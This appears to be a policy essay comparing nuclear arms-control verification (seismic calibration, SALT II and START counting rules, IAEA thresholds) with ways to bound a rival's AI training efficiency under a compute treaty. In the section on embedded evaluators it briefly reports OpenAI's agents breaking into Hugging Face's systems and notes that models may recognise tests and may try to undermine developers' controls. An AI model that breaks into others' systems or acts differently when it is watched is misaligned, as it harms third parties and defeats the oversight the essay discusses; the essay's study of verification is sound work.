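In a joint calibration for AI, the rival would train a model while inspectors counted the operations, as the CORRTEX cable independently measured the yield of the Soviet bomb. Both sides would then test the model and calculate the rival's efficiency, as outsiders can for a released model. Because efficiency can change with the size of the run, they would need to repeat this at several sizes, as a test site with varied geology needs several calibration explosions. Inspectors could learn the rival's trade secrets, as measurements close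 to a bomb can reveal something about its design.

The result would be less useful than a calibrated test site because algorithms, unlike geology, can change in secret. The rock under Kazakhstan was the same in 1988 as in 1976, so a single set of calibration explosions would correct the estimates for every earlier test as well as for later ones. A rival whose methods improve tenfold a year gains a factor of 1.3 in about six weeks, so a calibration as accurate as the one seismologists hoped for would be out of date within weeks.

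A rival could also train the calibration model with last year's methods and hold back its newer ones. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the argument that the Soviet Union would never have let Americans calibrate its test site if it had been cheating, since the result would have exposed its past tests. That inference was reasonable because the Soviet Union couldn't change the rock at the site. A rival's offer to calibrate its algorithms would be much weaker evidence of compliance, and the measured efficiency would only be a minimum.

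Nuclear testers could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity, which resembles using a secret method to get more from declared compute. At low frequencies, this can make the seismic signal up to 70 times smaller. But the Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could secretly dig a large and strong enough cavity for bombs above 10 kilotons, far below the treaty's limit. Engineering therefore restricted how much yield a tester could hide near that limit, whereas nobody has found a comparable restriction for algorithms.

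The treaty allowed each side to test only at declared sites, which kept tests on rock whose properties the other side could learn. MIRI's proposed list of approved training methods would do something similar for AI, but breaches would be harder to notice. Seismic stations can locate a large explosion outside the declared sites from the other side of the world. A training run that uses an unapproved method performs the same number of operations as one that doesn't, and only someone who reads the code could tell them apart.

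## Counting rules: charging each side with the most its weapons could carry

The argument over Soviet yields went on for so long partly because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty left each government to choose its own conversion from seismic readings to kilotons. The negotiators of the missile treaties had a similar problem, and they wrote the conversion into the text. By the 1970s one missile could carry several warheads. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but, as Pifer (2010), a retired American diplomat, points out in *New START*, they can't look inside a missile. So the negotiators agreed on counting rules, which assign a number to each missile whatever it really holds. If a side has n missiles of one type and the treaty assigns w warheads to that type, the charge is

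W = n × w

In the formula for effective compute, E = C × A, declared compute (C) corresponds to n and efficiency (A) to w. An outsider can learn C but has to settle on a value for A some other way.

### SALT II and the look-alike silos

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the treaty from the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Its text, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited launchers, not warheads. Each side was initially allowed 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981. At most 1,200 of these could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), warheads that one missile releases towards separate targets.

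The negotiators used flight tests to decide which missiles fell under the lower limit. If a type had ever flown with two or more MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. The Soviet RS-18, which Americans called the SS-19, had flown both ways, so an RS-18 with one warhead counted toward the 1,200 limit just as a fully loaded one did. Similarly, once a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted, except those used for tests and training.

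This rule was hard to apply where silos for different missiles looked the same. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, the governments disagreed over silos that looked alike from above. The Soviet side said that not all of them held MIRVed missiles. The treaty settled this by counting every launcher in both areas towards the MIRV limits. It also required silos converted or built later to have features, visible from outside, that showed which kind of missile they held, so a government that wanted a lower count had to make its silos distinguishable.

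SALT II also barred both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979, and from putting more than 14 warheads on any submarine missile. Each side could have at most 1,200 MIRVed missiles with at most 14 warheads each, for a maximum of 16,800 warheads on these missiles. This limit was very high, but it held as long as both sides obeyed the rules.

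The count also depended on what qualified as a release in a test. The American Trident C-4 missile was designed to carry eight warheads, but its official figure was seven, the most it had released in tests by May 1979. In some tests the missile had gone through the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead without letting one go, and the two sides agreed to count these simulated releases only in tests after that date.

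In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, and the treaty never entered into force. Its way of counting carried over to the next treaty.

### START I: a number for every missile

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, carried by at most 1,600 missiles and bombers. Article III of the treaty, which the U.S. State Department published as *START Treaty*, sets out how to count them.

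For each existing missile type, the two sides agreed on a number of warheads and recorded it in a shared database. The American Trident D-5, for example, counted as eight warheads. A new type counted as the most warheads it had carried in any flight test. Simulated releases now counted as real ones, so a side couldn't practise releasing eight warheads while actually releasing only four.

A side might still have tested a large new missile with one warhead to get a low warhead count. For most new types, the treaty therefore set a minimum based on throw-weight, roughly the weight a missile can deliver. The minimum was 40% of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. If a new missile could deliver 2,000 kilograms and its lightest tested warhead weighed 150 kilograms, 800 divided by 150 would give about 5.3, so the missile would count as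 at least five warheads even if it had only ever flown with one. The 40% rule did not automatically cover a missile with a front section of a fundamentally new design, but each side could have no more than two such types.

Neither side could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than the number assigned to it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, an American commentary on the treaty, describes the Soviet SS-11 as an exception to this ban. Some SS-11s carried three warheads that could not be aimed at separate targets, but each of these missiles counted as carrying only one.

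Bombers were a much larger exception. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one as eight. These discounts applied to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and each additional bomber counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. A nuclear bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. The treaty allowed 16 to 20 cruise missiles per bomber, according to the Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* (2010), so a fully loaded bomber counted at the discounted figure carried about twice as many warheads as it was counted for.

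Pifer explains that American negotiators pushed for the undercount because bombers are slower than missiles, have to get past air defences and can turn back after take-off. The negotiators thought bombers were less likely to tempt either side into a first strike. A counting rule can reflect a judgement about how dangerous a weapon is as well as a guess about how much it carries.

A side could also lower the assigned numbers for a few existing types by up to 1,250 warheads in total. If it removed more than two warheads from each missile of a type, it had to destroy the old warhead platforms and install new ones, presumably to make reloading harder.

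### New START: counting what was there

By 2009 the START I counting rules greatly overstated both sides' deployed warheads. In the last data exchange, in July of that year, the United States was counted as having more than 5,900 warheads. Pifer reports that it had deployed about 2,200, so the rules overstated the American force 2.7-fold. Russia was counted as having almost 3,900, about 1.5 times the 2,600 to 2,700 that most analysts believed it had.

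The rules charged the United States for some missiles it could no longer launch. It had retired its Peacekeeper missiles, but their empty silos still counted as deployed launchers, according to *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. So did 96 launch tubes on four submarines that could no longer fire ballistic missiles.

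New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, cut the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States planned to keep up to 336 Trident missiles. At eight warheads each under the old rule, they would have counted as 2,688, well over the limit even without land-based missiles or bombers. The navy was loading different numbers of warheads on different Tridents, but lighter loads did little to lower the count under that rule.

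The new treaty therefore counted the warheads each deployed missile actually carried, which required inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told NPR in *For the first time in decades* (2026) that each side's inspectors visited the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases. The two sides also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of weapons movements over the life of the treaty.

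Bombers remained the exception, with each counted as one warhead. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers in normal times, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The Heritage Foundation's working group objected that a bomber could carry 12 to 24 weapons, and cited a Russian press report that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads under a limit of 1,550. That is a fair criticism of the 1,550 figure, although the group also opposed much else in the treaty.

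Both sides met the limits by February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for its last five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in inspections after it launched its full-scale war on Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). A rule based on actual loads depends on access in a way that START I's rule did not. Without inspectors, the United States could still count Russian silos from space, but it had no agreed number of warheads to assign to each missile.

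New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty. The arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, an unnamed source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was taking place (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that they announced no concrete agreement on arms control.

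Analysts quoted in Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* fear that each side will now make worst-case assumptions about the other and add weapons accordingly. START I also used something close to a worst case, but both governments had agreed on the number, and without a treaty each chooses its own.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The IAEA also uses a counting rule, which has to account for a country's hidden skill at making bombs. Its threshold is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures go back to a 1967 United Nations document.

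Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, object that the amount depends on the designer's skill. They estimate that a designer of low technical ability needs about 3 kilograms of plutonium for a one-kiloton explosion and that a highly skilled one needs about 1. American designers had tested bombs with similarly small amounts in 1951. Cochran and Paine ask the IAEA to cut its figures about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of uranium-235. They argue that inspectors should assume any country has the necessary knowledge, because much of it is public and safeguards cover technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany.

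How threatening a stock of plutonium looks depends on how much each bomb is assumed to need. The CIA thought North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs by the usual rule of thumb. Cochran and Paine's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, said it could be enough for five or more with better techniques.

An IAEA spokesman conceded that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high. He said member states set the figures, and lowering them could easily double the $68 million the agency spent each year on inspections. In a formal reply, the head of the safeguards department wrote that repeated reviews, which covered the costs and the availability of weapons technology, had not justified a change. He added that inspectors always have some chance of detecting smaller diversions, so safeguards don't suddenly fail below 8 kilograms.

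Weapons experts also disagreed about the figure for plutonium. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, wanted it lowered to 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led bomb design at Los Alamos, accepted that experts could build a bomb with less than 8 kilograms but doubted that terrorists could, and he thought announcing a lower figure would be a mistake.

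Cochran and Paine's own example shows how a lower figure would disrupt a plant's operation. In a fuel plant, 15 kilograms of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment, and the operators can measure that amount only to within about 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. It approaches 8 kilograms after five years, but it passes 1 kilogram within the first year, and inspectors would then have to ask the operators to shut the plant and clean it out.

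The IAEA has fixed the skill factor at the level of a beginner, as a state would if it assumed that its rival used ordinary published methods. The dispute about AI is harder to settle because nobody knows how little training compute an expert needs to reach a given capability. In the nuclear case, American designers knew from their own tests how little material an expert needs, and outsiders could estimate it, so the parties only had to decide which known number to use.

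### Why worst-case counting worked for missiles

Missile negotiators could learn from flight tests how many warheads a missile could carry. A military is unlikely to rely on a missile to release ten warheads accurately without having tested it, and it can't hide a long-range test from the other side's radars and ships. START I also barred both sides, with limited exceptions, from encrypting the data their missiles sent back during tests.

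The ban on exceeding the tested number turned these observations into an upper bound. A test with eight warheads shows only that the missile can carry at least eight, just as a released model gives a minimum for its developer's efficiency. Once a government has promised never to test or load more than eight, and the other side can watch the tests and inspect a sample of missiles, eight is also the maximum.

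Both governments also had to accept being charged with warheads they didn't have. They could tolerate this because the limit of 6,000 was generous. In 2009 the United States was charged with almost that many, but it had already decided to deploy far fewer, so the overcount did it little harm. Once the limit fell to 1,550, the United States preferred to let Russian inspectors count its warheads.

### A counting rule for compute

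An analogous rule for AI would charge every developer with the best efficiency that anyone has demonstrated:

E_charged = C × A_best

where A_best is the highest efficiency that outsiders have measured on any model they can test and whose training compute they know. The test of a model takes the place of the flight test.

Suppose the capability line is 10^27 FLOP, measured in last year's methods, and the best method on record is 20 times as efficient as those. The rule then allows runs of up to 10^27 / 20, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Rivals X and Y each plan a run of 10^26 FLOP, X with the old methods and Y with a secret method that is 30 times as efficient.

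| Run | Declared compute (FLOP) | Real efficiency | Real effective compute | Charge under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as planned | 10^26 | 1 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Y, as planned | 10^26 | 30 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| X, cut to the limit | 5 × 10^25 | 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Y, cut to the limit | 5 × 10^25 | 30 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^27 |

Both planned runs break the rule, so each developer halves its run. Both then comply, with X 20 times below the line and Y 1.5 times above it.

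The rule has a clear advantage over an estimate because the parties can't argue about the answer. Anyone can multiply the two numbers, as anyone could count the launchers at Derazhnya, and nobody has to accuse a rival of hiding a secret method. The United States would have found it much harder to charge the Soviet Union with "likely" violations if the treaty had fixed a conversion from magnitude to yield. But the rule settles only whether a rival has complied, and the parties learn less about capability from compliance than they did with missiles. The best efficiency among the tested developers is only a high estimate for an untested one, even though the parties have agreed to treat it as a ceiling.

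### Where the rule fails

A_best never included Y's method because Y could test it inside its own data centre, where rivals couldn't observe it as they could a missile test across an ocean. Other developers learn how efficient a method is only when its owner releases a model or lets inspectors test one.

The rule also gives Y a reason to delay releasing a model that shows its efficiency of 30. The release would raise A_best to 30 and lower the limit from 5 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, for Y and for everyone else. Under START I, a test with more warheads raised the charge only for that type of missile. The owner also had to run the test to rely on the missile, whereas an AI developer can use its method without ever demonstrating it.

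Charging each developer with its own best demonstrated efficiency would be fairer to X, but it would make the problem of Y's hidden lead worse. The models that X and Y have released both show an efficiency of 1, so each could train with up to 10^27 FLOP. With its hidden efficiency, Y would then reach 3 × 10^28 effective FLOP, thirty times the limit.

Negotiators would also have to decide which demonstrations count. Based on the gains Mertens and colleagues measured for small models, the record gain would be 50-fold if only major developers counted, and the limit would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If small developers counted too, the record would be nearly 8,000-fold and the limit about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what GPT-3 used. Some of the most efficient small models learned from larger ones, so their efficiency is a poor guide to that of a frontier training run.

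START's negotiators avoided this problem by giving each missile type its own number and bargaining over awkward cases such as the SS-11. AI developers could similarly keep separate records for large runs, small runs and models trained on another model's output. They would then have to agree on each new model's class, and a missile's length and weight are much easier to check than the origin of a model's training data.

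Any agreed number would also go out of date. The number for a Trident D-5 never had to rise, because the missile could hold as many warheads in 2009 as in 1991. But if the best demonstrated efficiency grows tenfold a year, the limit in the example falls from 5 × 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^24 after one year and 5 × 10^23 after two. If the parties update the record only once a year, the recorded efficiency may be almost ten times too low just before each update, even if nobody is hiding anything.

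The overcounting would be harder to accept than it was for missiles. X's charge is 20 times its real effective compute, while the overcount for the United States in 2009 was 2.7-fold. X would also lose more, because it would have to give up a model it wanted to train, whereas the United States was being charged for warheads it had chosen to remove. START I let a government reduce its charge by destroying the platforms that held the extra warheads, but X has nothing comparable to destroy.

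The ban on exceeding the record is the hardest part of START I to copy. The parties could promise not to train any model with an efficiency above A_best, but while a country chooses how many warheads to load on a missile, a developer learns how efficient a training run was only afterward. A developer could therefore break the promise by accident, or break it deliberately with little risk, because the operation count would not reveal the violation. START I's throw-weight rule based the minimum number of warheads charged to a missile on a weight that the other side could estimate from test flights. The only comparable quantity for AI is the physical limit on learning, which is so far from current efficiency that a treaty based on it would ban nearly all training.

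## Ways to bound a rival's efficiency

A rival can get around a rule that counts compute by secretly using a method more efficient than any on record. To make declared compute an upper bound on the rival's capability, the other side has to restrict which methods the rival uses, slow its search for new ones, or measure its efficiency. Each of these requires more access to the rival's work than a declaration gives.

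### A list of approved methods

MIRI's draft agreement allows training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP only under supervision. MIRI proposes a "whitelist" for these runs, under which a developer could use any algorithm that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would treat anything newer as a sign of banned research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes a check in which the developer submits all the code for a run and reviewers confirm that every method in it is either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Software could do the reviewing and report only whether the code complies, so that no foreign inspector has to read the code.

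If the list of approved methods works, A_max for a supervised run is A_list, the efficiency of the best combination of those methods. A_list has to be estimated, since nobody will have tried every combination. Multiplying the methods' individual gains would probably overstate it, which is the safe direction for an upper bound, because gains overlapped in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. But those runs were tiny, and some gains grow with scale.

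The list handles secret methods better than a counting rule does. Suppose rival Y had its 30-fold method before the agreement. To use it in a supervised run, Y has to submit the code and presumably prove how old the method is. A_list then rises to 30, and the ceiling for a run at the limit becomes 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To keep the method secret, Y has to train without it.

Because the draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unsupervised, the ceiling for a rival that obeys the rules on training is the larger of two numbers:

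E ≤ max(10^24 × A_list, 10^22 × A_secret)

where A_secret is the efficiency of the best method the rival uses out of sight. A secret method raises the ceiling only once it is more than 100 times as efficient as the list. If research continued at 10× a year, that would take two years, and at 3× a year a little over four.

A list of algorithms also leaves out data, which mattered more than training recipes in Patel and Han's small runs. Scher suggests that inspectors could review training data too, and that an agreement could limit how much of that data other AI models may generate. But he admits that data improvements are hard to define and detect, and that methods for proving which data a developer used still need work.

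### Limits on new research

The draft agreement also restricts research into better methods, to keep A_secret from growing. Scher lists 28 ways to check that a country obeys. Some are meant to find covert projects, some to monitor known laboratories and chips, and some to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Several of these methods have precedents. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects because of their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no member has yet done so. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start at once, while most ways of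 monitoring what chips are doing need years of development.

Scher guesses that once such research is illegal, the effort going into it would fall to about 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. Turning that into a value for A requires an assumption about how progress depends on effort. The table starts from progress of 10× a year and shows two cases. In one, the logarithm of yearly progress falls in proportion to effort. In the other, it falls only with the square root of effort, because large numbers of researchers often duplicate each other's work.

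| Research effort that remains | How progress responds | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | In proportion | 1.26× | 10× |
| 10% | Square root | 2.1× | 1,450× |
| 1% | In proportion | 1.02× | 1.3× |
| 1% | Square root | 1.26× | 10× |

Over a ten-year treaty, the same guess about effort is consistent with both almost no progress in efficiency and a gain of more than a thousandfold. The guess also covers the whole world, whereas an upper bound has to hold for one rival. A state programme that ignores the ban could keep all of its staff. It would progress more slowly than before because it could no longer learn from others' publications, but nobody can say how much more slowly.

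### Caps on experimental compute

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so governments could also try to slow them by capping the compute they use for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much such caps would have achieved in the past. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

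| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Replaces the older LSTM design | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
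| ZeRO | Spreads training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at top speed could repeat all their experiments in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, took almost no operations to develop. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could test them by running only a few steps on a lot of hardware.

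A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP, would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s, the number Yudkowsky and Soares suggested for individuals. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. He thinks these figures overstate the effect, because researchers under a cap could run their hardware for longer or design experiments that need less compute.

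If losing half the innovations halved progress in logarithms, a rate of 10× a year would fall to about 3.2×, so a cap would slow the growth of A_max but not stop it. But the innovations differ greatly in value. The Transformer, whose advantage accounts for much of the historical gain, was among those that took the least compute to invent. On the other hand, an idea that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, and only some of the papers Barnett studied include large tests. Researchers under a cap might be unable to tell which of their ideas work at scale, and the cap would then slow progress more than we would expect from counting innovations.

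The compute used in experiments to develop each innovation has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took almost no operations. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research. Barnett warns that researchers who lack compute would probably adapt, and might turn to methods that help small models most. Those methods would do the most to undermine a treaty that relies on a compute limit.

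He lists other gaps in his data. The data cover published successes but not failed experiments, post-training, or anything closed companies have kept secret. The missing methods matter most to an outsider worried about an undisclosed lead.

A tight cap would be hard to enforce. Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable and knows of no way to find all such clusters.

### Testing models in confidence

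Instead of restricting the rival's efficiency, an outsider can measure it, for example by testing the rival's newest model, released or not, and comparing the result with the declared compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three difficulties: the testers need to know that they have the right model, both sides need to protect their secrets, and the tests have to measure something that matters. Some chips already have a secure mode that could be limited to running code both sides have approved. The testers could then check that the code and weights match those the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

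Competing companies have accepted something similar. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This is encouraging, but four American companies and an American nonprofit have much more reason to trust each other than two rival governments do.

Testing a model estimates A for only that model, which may be more capable than its score suggests. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR identified and treated certain runs. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A confidential test, like a test of a released model, therefore improves the central estimate of A but does not set an upper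 bound on it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders working inside the laboratory could see its methods directly. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, supported the idea in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

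Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. It has also hired the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

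OpenAI's narrower version came in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own safety tests. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one safety researcher complained that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat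 Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

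None of these evaluators has the job of measuring algorithmic efficiency, and the companies withhold much of the information evaluators would need to do so. Anthropic, for example, doesn't let its staff share details of model architecture with METR. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up comes closest to a useful number, but its interval is wide. If efficiency used to improve 3× a year and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the interval implies that efficiency now improves by about 12× to 390× a year. An evaluator with full access to the code could estimate efficiency much better, but a company that won't show its architecture to an invited nonprofit is unlikely to show it to a foreign government.

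### Joint calibration runs

The two sides could run an experiment similar to the joint nuclear experiments of 1988. The rival would hand over the code for a declared run, and technicians in a data centre that both sides trust would train models of several sizes with that code and with the reference methods. They would then compare how much compute the two approaches needed to reach the same loss. This would give A at each size, and the trend across sizes would give an estimate of A for the full run.

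Nobody seems to have proposed in detail how to measure a rival's efficiency on trusted hardware, but proposals for checking compute declarations include suitable facilities. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating parts of a declared run in a mutually trusted data centre, and Baker and colleagues want small clusters that both sides can physically guard. Repeating part of the real run would also make it harder for the rival to use last year's methods for the measurement and hide its newer ones. If the repeated steps produce the same weights as the original, the code is probably genuine. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool such a check.

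Calibration is much cheaper under a low limit. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, training at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 with the rival's code takes about 1% of the run's compute. The parties then have to extrapolate over only two orders of magnitude, compared with nearly six for Gundlach and colleagues. They could even repeat the whole run for around $1 million, by MIRI's estimate. Repeating a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $350 million at 2024 prices.

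A calibration alone goes out of date as soon as the rival improves its methods. Combined with an approved list of methods, it could last, because the parties would calibrate those methods and then only check that later runs use nothing else. The ceiling would still assume that reviewers recognise new methods, that the data don't improve, and that post-training and tools add little afterwards. It would hold only for supervised runs.

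### Objections to relying on access

Research is much harder to monitor than chips. An important method may be a few lines of code that one person can memorise. It helps that perhaps only tens of thousands of people can improve frontier AI, and Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since a hidden site could both test ideas and use the results.

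States may also refuse to open classified programmes, as they may with military data centres. Barnett points out that this causes trouble even if no such programme exists, because the other side cannot confirm its absence. He takes some hope from the START treaties, under which two governments that deeply distrusted each other accepted intrusive inspections. But those inspectors were counting warheads, whose general design both sides already understood, whereas an inspector who learned a rival's best training method could take it home and use it.

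AI may make it pointless to monitor people. Scher expects AI to be doing a large share of AI research, possibly all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret programme would then need only chips, and would have few employees who could be interviewed or become whistleblowers. His guess that effort would fall to 1–10% rests largely on people obeying the law, but copies of an AI researcher can't be sent to prison. Governments could monitor what models are doing, or allow chips to run only approved models, and Scher notes that people object less to close surveillance of AI systems than to surveillance of people. But a useful AI researcher may need few chips, so the monitoring would have to cover nearly all chips.

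These measures would also prevent much useful work. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' devices, secure rooms without phones, and lie detectors, and he warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. One option to keep AI systems from doing AI research is to limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data. That would probably make the permitted models much worse at programming, one of their most common uses.

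### Whether compute is still needed

A state with inspectors in its rival's laboratories can test the rival's models directly, so it has little need to infer those models' capability from compute. A direct test of hacking, for example, captures the combined effect of general efficiency and any special skill at hacking, while an outsider using the formula has to guess both A and T.

Compute would still help inspectors detect hidden training runs and research. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did, lets inspectors verify parts of the record, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. This requires an exact count of operations but no estimate of capability. Declared compute can also expose secret research. Suppose a supervised run of 10^24 FLOP, declared to use only listed methods with an A of 1, produces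 a model that scores like one trained with 10^25 FLOP. Either the list is wrong or the rival has used something that isn't on it. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasting errors suggest that a tenfold excess would stand out, while a twofold one could easily be noise. Scher would treat such a result only as a reason to investigate.

A limit on compute can stop a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test. Even with complete access, the parties would need some value for efficiency, A, to set that limit.

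A confidential test of a rival's model requires only the finished model and a secure chip, but putting an upper bound on the rival's efficiency requires the training code, the data and some knowledge of what researchers are doing elsewhere in the country. A rival that refuses the test is unlikely to grant this further access, which leaves the outsider with the declared compute and its own estimate of the rival's efficiency, A.
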